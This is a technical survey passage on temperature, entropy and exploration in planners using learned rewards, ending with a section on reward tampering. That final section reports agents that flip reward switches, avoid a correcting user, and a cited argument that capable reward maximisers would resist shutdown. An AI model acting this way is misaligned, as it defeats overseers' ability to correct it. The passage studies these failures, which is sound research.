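Recent work adjusts the costs and the temperature but keeps the basic method. *DM-MPPI* (2025) sums costs for the goal and control effort and a penalty for breaking constraints, then applies the usual exponential weights. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) subtracts the lowest sampled cost before exponentiating, which has the same purpose as m in the table version.

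*Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) lowers the temperature λ as the planner refines its plan, because the planner recovers the true optimum of a deterministic system only as λ approaches zero. It also makes the noise variance proportional to λ, so the search narrows as λ falls.

A learned reward fits into any of these planners as the score of each simulated step, as it does in Bakshi and Bose's planner.

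Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, tested learned dynamics models with the task's own reward. They trained the models on 500 recorded episodes for each of five simulated bodies. Their planner used the *cross-entropy method*, which updates the plan from the highest-scoring action sequences and has no temperature. For four of the five bodies, planning with the learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator. It failed for the most complex body, the humanoid, where the planner exploited errors in the model.

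### Weighted trajectories are optimistic when outcomes are random

If the dynamics model is stochastic and each plan is simulated only once, a plan that got lucky in its run gets a large weight. *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control* (2022) gives MPPI's objective as −ln E[exp(−cost/λ)]. The expectation is over both the model's random outcomes and the planner's random actions, so the exponential is applied before averaging over either.

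Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reaches the same weighting from probability theory. He attaches an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, which marks the step as optimal with probability exp(r/τ). This is a valid probability only if no reward is positive, which he can arrange by subtracting the highest reward from all of them. Given that every step was optimal, a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the dynamics times exp(return/τ). Working backwards from the last step gives

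Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ ln E[exp(V(next state)/τ)]

Take the gamble from the previous section, which pays 2 or 0 with equal chance, and compare it with a certain reward of 1.2. At τ = 0.5 the gamble scores

0.5 × ln(0.5 × exp(4) + 0.5 × exp(0)) = 0.5 × ln 27.8 = 1.66

so it beats the certain 1.2, although its mean is only 1.0.

Levine traces the error to conditioning on every step being optimal, which changes the dynamics as well as the actions. Under that condition, the gamble yields 2 with probability 27.3/27.8 = 0.98. The formula gives the value the agent would get if it could bias the coin, subject to a penalty of τ times the biased coin's KL divergence from the fair coin. The biased coin yields 1.96 on average, and the penalty is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, which leaves 1.66.

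Bad outcomes hardly affect this score. The table compares the gamble with a worse one that pays 2 or −10.

| Temperature τ | Score of 2 or 0 (mean 1) | Score of 2 or −10 (mean −4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.29 |

Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse, because both scores then approach 2, the value of the best possible outcome. An engineer who lowers τ to get closer to the greedy policy gets a risk-seeking policy instead.

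Levine's correction is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the policy change. The backward calculation then gives the soft Bellman equation with γ = 1, where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(next state)]

This formula averages over outcomes first and exponentiates only over actions, which the agent controls. The gamble now has a Q-value of 1.0 at every temperature. At τ = 0.5, the agent takes it with probability 0.40, compared with 0.72 under the optimistic formula.

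An MPPI planner can approximate this correction by simulating each action sequence several times and averaging the returns before exponentiating them. Averaging K independent runs reduces the optimism as much as multiplying the temperature in the formula by K. With five runs at τ = 0.5, the gamble's score falls to 1.19, just below the certain reward, and with ten to 1.10. Lutter and colleagues similarly average over several dynamics models trained on the same data, so a plan that succeeds in only one model gains less.

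Averaging over runs of a fixed action sequence doesn't make it equivalent to a policy, because a policy can choose its next action based on what has happened so far. Replanning after each real step makes up part of the difference.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also criticises the framing in Levine's tutorial. The paper reinterprets K-learning, a method O'Donoghue published in 2018, as a modification of that framework.

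### Tree search with soft values

A tree search can respond to outcomes because it stores a separate node for each state it reaches. *Monte Carlo tree search* starts with the current state as the root. Each simulation follows actions down the tree until it reaches a state without a node, adds one and estimates its value. It then uses the result to update the Q-values back along the path. The search concentrates its simulations on promising branches instead of covering the whole state space.

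The standard version of Monte Carlo tree search, UCT, picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + c√(ln N(s)/N(s, a)), where N counts visits and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. In *Maximum Entropy Monte-Carlo Planning*, Xiao, Mei and colleagues replaced this rule with a softmax. Their method, MENTS, draws each action from the softmax over the current soft Q-values, mixed with a small and shrinking share of random actions. After each simulation, MENTS sets each Q-value along the visited path to the reward plus the soft value of the next node. A learned reward would be used in this update, and the temperature affects both how actions are drawn and the soft value. After the last simulation, MENTS recommends the action with the highest soft Q-value at the root.

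Xiao and colleagues proved that, for large t, the probability that MENTS recommends a wrong action after t simulations is at most C t exp(−t/(ln t)³) for some constant C. This bound eventually falls far faster than the corresponding rate for UCT, 1/t. With C = 1, though, the MENTS bound is still above 1 at 1,000 simulations and about 0.03 at 10,000. In their experiments, MENTS nevertheless needed fewer simulations than UCT, both on artificial trees and on Atari games.

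The proof also requires a low enough temperature. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when the temperature is too high, using a chain of ten states. In each state the agent can continue, or stop and collect a reward that starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 per state. Continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. UCT stops in the first state for 0.9, while MENTS quickly finds the reward of 1.

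With the final reward cut to 0.5, stopping at once is best. At τ = 1, continuing still has a soft Q-value of 2.74, against 0.9 for stopping, because it leads to ten different endings and each adds entropy. MENTS therefore converges to the wrong recommendation, and running more simulations makes that recommendation more certain.

Painter and colleagues prove that MENTS finds the best action if τ is at most Δ/(3H ln n). Here Δ is the smallest non-zero gap between the Q-values of two actions in a state, H is the number of steps and n is the number of actions. For the two corridors, the bound is 0.1/(3 × 2 × 0.693) = 0.024, which is six times lower than the temperature at which the preference switches, 0.144. They also found that a temperature this low can make MENTS explore too little.

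Boltzmann Tree Search draws actions from a softmax during the search but backs up ordinary maximum values. Given enough simulations, it finds the best action at any temperature, because the temperature affects only which actions the search tries. A second method, DENTS, adds an entropy bonus that can shrink as visits accumulate. Both methods recommend a final action using ordinary Q-values rather than the soft policy.

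*Planning and Learning Using Adaptive Entropy Tree Search* (2021) keeps the soft values and adjusts the temperature until the tree reaches a chosen level of entropy. It reports higher scores than MENTS on Atari.

All the methods that Painter and colleagues compare avoid the optimism of weighted trajectories because they average over outcomes before applying the softmax. If the search tries the gamble 100 times and wins 52 times, the gamble's Q-value is the average, 1.04.

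### MuZero and visit counts

MENTS assumes that a simulator is available. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero, a tree search program that learns its own simulator. MuZero compresses the current observation into a hidden state. A dynamics network takes that state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. Another network outputs a value and a first guess at the policy. The researchers trained all the parts together to predict rewards, values and policies, without requiring a hidden state to match anything in the real environment.

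MuZero learns to predict rewards from the game itself, so the true rewards are observed during training. In board games, the only reward is the final win, draw or loss. To make MuZero follow human judgments, engineers would first need a reward model to supply the rewards.

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which is given the rules, at chess, shogi and Go. It also beat R2D2, the previous best method on Atari, in 42 of 57 games. The search used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. More search helped a lot in Go, even when thinking times were far longer than in training. In Atari the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute to a less accurate model.

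The Q-values in MuZero's tree contain no entropy, and they affect its final policy only through the search's visit counts. MuZero takes each action with probability proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) is the number of times the search chose that action at the root. If three actions received 60, 30 and 10 visits, their probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1, and 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. Since N^(1/T) equals exp((ln N)/T), this is a softmax over the logarithms of the visit counts. Unlike τ, T therefore does not depend on the units of the reward.

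*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) sets T to 1 at the start of training and multiplies it by 0.95 every 5,000 training steps, so T is 0.36 after 100,000 steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lowering T in this way is still common, and agents often take the most visited action after training.

A second temperature sits inside the search. AlphaZero and MuZero select the action with the highest

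Q(a) + c × ρ(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where ρ is the policy network's guess and N is the total number of visits. Engineers designed this rule by hand, but Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the resulting visit shares track the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(ρ from π)

Here λ is c√N/(n + N) for n actions. It falls roughly as 1/√N, so the search relies less on ρ as it continues.

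The divergence takes its arguments in the reverse order from the penalty that gives a softmax. The solution is λρ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability falls in inverse proportion to the gap between α and its Q-value, much more slowly than the exponential fall in a softmax.

Suppose the search Q-values at the junction stay at 1.0 for left and 0.9 for right, with c = 1 and a uniform ρ:

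| Simulations | λ | Probability of left, Grill's solution | Probability of left, softmax at the same λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.136 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 800 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

With 50 simulations the two policies are nearly the same, but with 800 the right corridor has almost three times the probability that a softmax would give it.

Visit counts also respond slowly when the search finds a very good branch near the end, because they still reflect the earlier simulations. Grill and colleagues therefore computed their solution directly from the Q-values and used it in place of the counts. Their version outperformed AlphaZero's on Atari and on continuous control, especially when the search had few simulations.

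### Training an actor and a critic on imagined rollouts

An agent that trains its policy in advance on simulated experience usually also has a *critic* network, which estimates Q-values, and an *actor* network, which outputs the policy. Both learn from imagined rollouts, which are trajectories simulated by the dynamics model.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, provide the version with soft Q-values. They designed it for recorded real experience, without a dynamics model. To run it in imagination, an engineer replaces each recorded transition with a simulated one, scored by r̂. The critic then learns to predict

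r̂(s, a) + γ V(next state), where V = average over the actor's actions of [Q(a) − τ ln π(a)]

This definition of V avoids the integral. If the actor follows the softmax policy, the bracketed expression has the same value for every action. In the earlier example with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the best action gives 2 − ln 0.665 = 2.41 and the worst gives 0 − ln 0.090 = 2.41. For any other actor, the value from a single sampled action averages to that actor's own soft value, which is lower than the softmax policy's.

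Random outcomes do not make the Q-values optimistic here, because the critic minimises squared error and so learns the average of its targets over the possible next states. The temperature sets the weight on entropy in V and the sharpness of the softmax that the actor is trained to match.

The actor normally outputs a Gaussian distribution, which is easy to sample. Training reduces the Gaussian's KL divergence from the softmax, which is exp(Q/τ) divided by a normalising constant. That constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the algorithm still doesn't need to compute the integral. With exact tables, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating the two steps reaches the best policy the actor can represent. With neural networks, the algorithm takes only a small gradient step for each, and the guarantee no longer holds.

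If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the softmax has two peaks with a gap between them, but a Gaussian actor has only one peak. The divergence heavily penalises probability placed in the gap, so the actor tends to cover only one of the softmax's peaks. It avoids MPPI's averaged path into the obstacle, but loses the second route, which the soft policy would have kept.

Dreamer, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is the best-known agent that learns in imagination: its actor and critic train on rollouts of latent states and rewards predicted by its dynamics model. In its second and third versions, the entropy bonus applies only to the actor's current choice, and the critic estimates future reward without entropy bonuses. These versions are therefore closer to Boltzmann exploration than to the soft policy.

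## How does the temperature trade exploration against exploitation?

An agent exploits when it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and explores when it takes another action to find out whether the estimates are right. The temperature τ sets the balance between the two. The softmax policy approaches the greedy policy as τ approaches zero, and the uniform policy as τ grows without limit.

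Exploration helps only if the agent has something left to learn. The harm it does is therefore easiest to measure when the learned reward and the dynamics model are both correct, because randomness then has no benefit.

### What randomness costs

With n actions in every state, the return that the soft policy loses has a simple upper limit:

lost return ≤ τ × ln n × 1/(1 − γ)

The last factor is the effective horizon. The proof compares the soft policy with the greedy one. Write R for a policy's expected return and H for its expected discounted sum of entropies. The soft policy has the highest possible R + τH, so

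R(soft) + τ H(soft) ≥ R(greedy) + τ H(greedy)

The greedy policy has no entropy, so the loss R(greedy) − R(soft) is at most τ H(soft). With n actions, the entropy in a single state is at most ln n, so H(soft), the discounted sum over all steps, is at most ln n/(1 − γ). With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 × 2.30 × 100 = 2.3.

The same limit holds for a softmax over ordinary Q-values, because that policy loses at most τ ln n in each state compared with the best action, and the discounted losses add up to at most that limit.

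A similar comparison shows that a higher temperature never raises the return of the soft policy. Given the soft policies for two temperatures, each scores at least as high as the other on the entropy-regularized objective at its own temperature. Adding these two inequalities shows that the hotter policy has at least as much entropy. Since the colder policy scores at least as high at the colder temperature without having more entropy, it must have at least as much return.

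The two-corridor example has two decisions and no discounting, so the effective horizon is 2 and the limit is τ × 2 ln 2, or about 1.39τ.

| Temperature τ | Probability of going right | Probability of opening the empty door | Expected return | Lost return | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | below 0.001 | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.108 | 0.693 |
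| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | none |

At τ = 0.1, almost all the loss comes from going right, which lowers the reward by 0.1 each time. At higher temperatures the empty door accounts for more of the loss, and a uniform policy opens it a quarter of the time. The limit is loose here, partly because choosing randomly between the two equal doors on the right adds entropy without lowering the reward.

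### A temperature needs a reward scale

The temperature τ has the same units as the reward. If one action's Q-value is higher than another's by τ, the policy takes the higher-valued action 2.7 times as often, and if the difference is 2.3τ, ten times as often.

Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving τ, even when the agent plans several steps ahead, because doubling both the rewards and τ doubles every soft value and leaves the policy unchanged. If the four doors gave rewards of 2.0, 0, 1.8 and 1.8, a robot at τ = 1 would behave exactly as it now does at τ = 0.5.

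Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning the optimal policy is the same at any reward scale. With an entropy bonus, the temperature has to compensate for the scale, and a poorly chosen temperature can drastically reduce performance.

A learned reward makes this worse, because comparisons only loosely determine its scale. Suppose engineers retrain r̂ on more consistent labels and all its scores double. In the two-corridor example, a planner kept at τ = 0.5 would then get a true reward of 0.935 instead of 0.892, even though the task is the same. Standardising the output of r̂ before planning avoids such unintended changes in behaviour.

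### Tuning towards an entropy target

Haarnoja and colleagues dealt with the scale problem in 2018 by fixing the entropy instead of the temperature. Their agent maximises its return while keeping its average entropy at or above a target. The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier on this constraint, and the algorithm adjusts it during training by gradient steps on

τ × (current entropy − target entropy)

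Minimising this expression lowers τ when the policy is more random than the target and raises it when the policy is less random. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can stay nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and explore more where the choice is uncertain.

The usual target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, which *MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) describes as a simple heuristic. Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, so a target of −1 for a single steering command corresponds to a uniform distribution over a width of 0.37, or about 18% of the range if the command runs from −1 to 1.

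Haarnoja and colleagues compared this version with one whose temperature they had tuned by hand for each simulated control task. The automatic version worked well on all the tasks, and they concluded that it largely removed the need for tuning per task. They also used soft actor-critic to train a small four-legged robot to walk, which took about two hours of real-world training.

An entropy target has no reward units, so if all the rewards double, the tuned temperature doubles and the policy doesn't change. But someone still has to pick the target, and a wrong one lowers the return at every reward scale. With a target of 1.24 for the total entropy of the two corridor decisions, the robot earns 89.2% of the best possible reward whether that reward is 1 or 1,000.

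### Tasks that need precise actions

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, built a small task in which the entropy bonus leads the agent to the wrong state. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. The agent then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1 and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

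The best plan is obviously to enter the good state and pick a number near zero. At τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, however, the soft Q-values of the first choice are

good state: 0.99 × ln(0.2 × exp(1) + 1.8 × exp(−20)) = −0.603

bad state: 0.99 × ln(2 × exp(−1)) = −0.304

The numbers 0.2, 1.8 and 2 are the widths of the ranges, since the sum over actions is now an integral. The good state is better by 2 in reward, but success there requires a number from a tenth of the range, while any number is acceptable in the bad state. This lowers the good state's entropy by ln 10 = 2.30 relative to the bad state's. The bad state therefore ranks higher at τ = 1, and the order reverses once τ falls below 2/2.30 = 0.87.

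An exact softmax would enter the bad state 57% of the time. The trained soft actor-critic did worse. Its Gaussian actor settled in the middle of the wrong half, so almost every run ended with −1. Zhang and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, without an entropy bonus, and it learned to enter the good state.

The limit of τ ln n per step does not apply here, because a continuous range contains infinitely many actions. The possible loss depends on how narrow the range of good actions is, and a task can make that range arbitrarily narrow. Zhang and colleagues generalize this by inserting extra states into any task with continuous actions. They choose the rewards and ranges in those states so that the soft policy becomes the worst possible one while the ordinary optimal policy keeps its value. This proves that no general guarantee exists at a fixed temperature. Experiments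 would have to show how often real tasks resemble the construction.

In a comparison on six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each, soft actor-critic did worse than PPO on three: keeping a car on a path at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a line, and walking with a four-legged robot. It did better on balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall, and hopping on one leg. In the quadrotor task, it learned well with simplified dynamics but always failed with realistic ones, where the agent has to control all four rotors separately.

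The two algorithms differ in more than entropy, so the scores alone don't identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues ran two more informative tests. First, they trained a second Q-network on the same data without the entropy term. When the car was about to leave the path, this network gave high values only to a small range of actions that braked and steered back. The soft Q-values were highest in a broad region of actions that took the car further off course. Second, they changed soft actor-critic to use the second network's values wherever the two networks' values differed greatly. This mostly corrected the driving and the flying. The method isn't practical with many action dimensions, because it compares the networks across the whole action range.

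Tuning the temperature automatically helped on only some of the tasks that need precision, and it still didn't beat PPO on them. A single target for average entropy can't lower the entropy only at the few states where precision matters.

The same distortion helped in the wall task. The agent can get past the wall in one step by aiming beyond its end, but PPO moved to the area in front of the wall, where getting closer to the goal earns an immediate reward, and stayed stuck there. Soft actor-critic kept trying other directions and found the way around. An entropy bonus makes an agent less likely to settle on the first decent option, which helps or hurts depending on whether the agent can recover from a bad action.

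### The temperature in planning and the temperature in acting

A soft planner uses the temperature both in the soft values and in the final softmax. Engineers can choose these two temperatures separately, and the two-corridor example shows what happens to the return when they do:

| Temperature in the soft values | Return with greedy actions | Return with softmax actions at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
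| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.892 |

If the robot plans at a temperature of 0.5 but acts greedily, it goes right every time and earns 0.9, because planning at that temperature gives the right corridor the higher soft Q-value. To earn 1.0, it also needs a planning temperature below 0.144, where the left corridor has the higher soft Q-value.

Haarnoja and colleagues trained soft actor-critic with random actions but tested it with the mean action of its Gaussian policy. Their test scores therefore don't reflect the reward lost to random actions, though the policy still comes from soft Q-values. In the good-or-bad-state task, the mean action lies in the wrong half, so switching off the randomness wouldn't help.

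The two temperatures also carry different risks. A bad action in the planner's simulation wastes some computing time, whereas the same action in the real environment can reduce reward or damage a robot. But acting in the real environment also produces data that no simulation can supply, which is the main reason for acting at random while the agent is still learning.

### Why softmax exploration is undirected

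A softmax is a poor way to collect that data because it ignores how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose an agent estimates one action's reward at 0.5 after 1,000 tries and another's at 0.4 after two tries. At τ = 0.1, it takes the second action with probability 0.27. That probability would be the same if the estimate of 0.4 came from 1,000 tries, even though another try would then teach the agent almost nothing.

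Random choices are also unlikely to produce a long sequence of correct actions. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices between two actions, and the agent gets no signal along the way, a uniform policy finds the reward about once in a million attempts. Sukhija and colleagues call this exploration undirected, since the agent tries random sequences of actions instead of seeking out what it doesn't know.

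Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, worked out the consequences for the simplest learning problem, the *multi-armed bandit*. The agent chooses among K actions over T rounds, and each action gives a random reward with a fixed average. There are no states to plan through. The *regret* is the total expected reward the agent loses by not always taking the best action. If the agent keeps making mistakes at a constant rate, its regret grows in proportion to T. With the best methods, it grows only as ln T.

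The agent applies a softmax to the average reward it has received from each action and lowers the temperature over time. If two actions have true average rewards that differ by Δ, this temperature schedule can fail in two ways.

If the temperature τ falls too slowly, the agent takes the worse action too often, even with perfect estimates. It takes that action with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)), where Δ is the difference between the two actions' expected rewards. For the regret over T rounds to grow only as ln T, this probability has to fall about as fast as 1/t, where t is the current round. The temperature must therefore fall roughly as Δ/ln t.

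If the agent lowers the temperature τ too quickly, an unlucky early reward can make it abandon the better action permanently. Suppose the worse action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the better one gives 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and 0 otherwise. If the better action gives 0 on its first try, its estimated reward is 0, and the agent tries it again in any given round with probability at most exp(−0.5/τ). When τ = 1/(c ln t) in round t, with c > 2, this probability is at most t^(−c/2), and its sum over all future rounds is finite. There is therefore a fixed positive probability that the agent never tries the better action again and loses Δ on average in every remaining round.

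In this example Δ is below 0.5, so Δ/ln t is eventually lower than 1/(2 ln t). A smooth schedule that lowers the temperature enough to exploit therefore also lowers it enough to lock in an early mistake.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues summarise this as a failure of every monotone schedule, but their proofs don't cover all of them, because the second argument requires a low temperature from the first round. They describe their own working schedule as nonmonotone, although it never raises the temperature. It holds τ at 1 for the first 16eK ln T/Δ² rounds and then drops it to Δ/ln(tΔ²), which gives a regret of at most 16eK ln T/Δ² + 9K/Δ².

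That schedule has little practical use because the agent must know both Δ and T in advance. It can also be extremely slow. With ten actions, a gap of 0.01 and a million rounds, the formula gives a first phase of 60 million rounds.

### Scaling the noise to the number of tries

A better fix starts from another way to sample from a softmax. For each action, the agent draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by τ and adds it to the action's estimate. It then takes the action with the highest sum, which gives exactly the softmax probabilities. This procedure makes the softmax's flaw easy to see, because every estimate gets noise of the same size, no matter how many times the agent has tried that action.

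Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose *Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration*, which multiplies the noise for each action by C/√N instead of τ, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action and C is a constant. The error of an average also shrinks as 1/√N, so the noise shrinks at the same rate as the uncertainty. With C = 0.5, which suits rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is 0.25 after four tries and 0.05 after 100. The agent keeps giving an action with low early rewards more chances until it has tried the action often enough to trust the estimate.

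The table compares how the regret grows, leaving out constants and assuming that every worse action has the same gap Δ. UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard method that adds a bonus to each action's estimate, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries that action more often.

| Method | Growth for a given gap | Growth whatever the gap | Must know Δ and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, warm and then cold | K ln T/Δ² | not given | yes |
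| Boltzmann-Gumbel | K (ln T)²/Δ | √(KT) × ln K | no |
| UCB | K ln T/Δ | √(KT ln T) | no |

For a given gap, the bound for Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration is worse than UCB's by a factor of ln T. In the worst case over all gaps, its bound grows more slowly with T than UCB's but faster with the number of actions, K. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the factor ln K can't be removed. If the engineers underestimate the noise in the rewards, the guarantee still holds, but with a penalty that grows exponentially with the true noise variance. For rewards with occasional extreme values, replacing the plain average with a more robust one gives bounds of the same form.

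Their experiment used ten actions over a million rounds. Nine gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.50, and the best did so with probability 0.51. The most a method can lose in expected reward, compared with always choosing the best action, is 10,000. Both Boltzmann-Gumbel bounds are larger than this once the constants are included, so only the experiment shows how the methods compare at this size.

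The first experiment included three softmax versions, with a temperature that was constant, fell as 1/ln t, or fell as 1/√t. Some did reasonably well when their settings happened to be well chosen. In the second experiment, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues set the first 5,000 rewards of the best action to zero. Every softmax version failed to identify that action, while UCB and Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration still performed well. A start this bad would practically never occur by chance, so this stress test provides little evidence about typical losses.

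UCB also has problems when the reward model has the wrong form. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) describes high-temperature softmax sampling as generally more reliable in this case than LinUCB, a linear version of UCB, because the softmax action probabilities are more likely to converge.

### Regret over many steps

When actions also change the state, an early mistake can keep the agent away from whole regions of the task. In *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first regret bound for standard Q-learning in discounted tasks that never end. The agent learns ordinary Q-values in a table, without a dynamics model, and takes softmax actions at temperature 1/(b ln t), where b sets how fast the temperature falls.

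The bound on the regret after N steps has two terms. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors of the effective horizon, they are

N^(0.5 + 4a) and N^(1 − b × gap/2)

Here a is b times the highest possible return, and the bound requires a to be at most 1/8. The gap is the smallest difference in Q-value between a best action and a worse one in any state. Faster cooling increases the first term, which comes from errors in the Q-values, and shrinks the second, which comes from taking worse actions to explore.

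The condition on a makes the cooling very slow. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, so b can be at most 0.0125. After a million steps the temperature is still about 5.8. If two actions differ by 0.1, the agent takes the better one with probability only 0.504. For that gap, the bound grows roughly as N^0.999. Even with the largest gap the rewards allow, the best choice of b gives only about N^0.944.

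Singh and colleagues do better with an agent that takes a uniformly random action with a small probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise follows a softmax that cools quickly. Its regret grows at a rate close to N^0.9 whatever the gap, while methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, such as UCB, achieve √N. These are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that a softmax agent performs this badly. As in the bandit results, the right speed of cooling depends on a gap that the agent doesn't know.

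### Adding information gain

MaxInfoRL, the method that Sukhija and colleagues developed, keeps the softmax but adds a term for what the agent would learn:

π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ + I(a))

The *information gain* I(a) measures how much the agent would learn about the dynamics and the reward from the outcome of an action. To estimate it, Sukhija and colleagues train several dynamics models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. For each predicted quantity, the gain is ln(1 + variance between the models/variance of the noise). As data about an action accumulate, the predictions converge and the gain disappears.

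In the earlier example, the action with an estimate of 0.4 has been tried twice. The variance of its average is half the noise variance, so I is ln 1.5 = 0.41. For the action with 1,000 tries, I is nearly zero. Including I raises the probability of the uncertain action from 0.27 to 0.36, and this probability falls back towards 0.27 as the agent tries the action more often. At a very high temperature, the Q-values have almost no effect, and the policy favours the most informative actions instead of choosing all actions with equal probability.

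In practice the two bonuses differ in size, so the algorithm gives each its own temperature. It tunes the entropy temperature as soft actor-critic does. Information gain has no general target, because the amount still available depends on the task and the data collected so far. The algorithm therefore requires the policy to gain at least as much information as a slowly updated copy of itself.

Combined with soft actor-critic, MaxInfoRL matched or beat the other methods on a range of simulated control tasks, each run with five seeds. The differences were clearest when Sukhija and colleagues penalized large actions, which made doing nothing a local optimum. Plain soft actor-critic performed poorly in this setting, especially when balancing a pole on a cart and when walking. The information bonus slightly delayed learning when a humanoid robot only had to stand, a task with little to explore.

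The method has weaker support from theory than from experiments. The proof that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds applies only to bandits, and only to a different version of the method, which takes the most informative action with a small probability and otherwise takes the one that looks best. For the softmax version, Sukhija and colleagues prove only that the updates converge.

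Information gain also doesn't remove the entropy trap in tasks that need precise actions. The standard version still rewards entropy, so a state in which any action will do keeps its advantage after the agent has learned everything about it. The method allows an entropy temperature of zero, which would avoid this. The main extra computation is training several dynamics models. An agent that plans with a learned model has to train at least one anyway, but Sukhija and colleagues used their models only to compute the bonus and left planning with them to future work.

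## Where do errors in a learned reward come from, and how does planning amplify them?

A planner applies the learned reward r̂ mostly to actions that the agent never carries out. Bakshi and Bose's planner, for example, simulates 256 sequences of 20 actions before each real action, so it computes r̂ 5,120 times.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists four advantages of using a reward model inside the search. The agent can discover an unacceptable outcome in simulation and avoid it without first causing it. Engineers can show people simulated events that haven't happened yet and ask for feedback. A change to r̂ takes effect at the next decision, because the planner recomputes its values from the new scores. If r̂ for the right-hand doors in the two-corridor example rose from 0.9 to 1.1, a greedy robot would turn right immediately, with no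 further experience. Finally, an agent that judges simulated futures by its current reward model gains nothing by tampering with that model.

All four advantages depend on r̂ being accurate for actions the agent has never taken. A robot that has never fallen down a staircase will avoid doing so only if r̂ gives the simulated fall a low score. Asking people about simulated events can provide some of the missing feedback, but Leike and colleagues warn that simulated videos of unfamiliar states may leave out important details or make no sense to the people judging them.

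### Does planning remove the reason to tamper?

*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the code of r̂ or the feedback that trains it. Suppose the junction has a switch that sets every later reward to 10. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive would flip it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent, if capable enough, would also have a reason to stop people from turning it off or undoing the change.

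When a planner scores simulated futures with its current r̂, flipping the switch on the way to the left corridor's first door doesn't raise the score, because the door scores 1.0 either way.

Several proofs support this argument. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that if an agent uses its current utility function to evaluate changes to that function, at least one optimal policy leaves it unchanged. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that essentially all optimal policies do so if the agent also anticipates how a modification would change its later behaviour.

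These proofs guarantee protection for the current reward function even if it is wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1.

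| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward and anticipates later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and collects diamonds |

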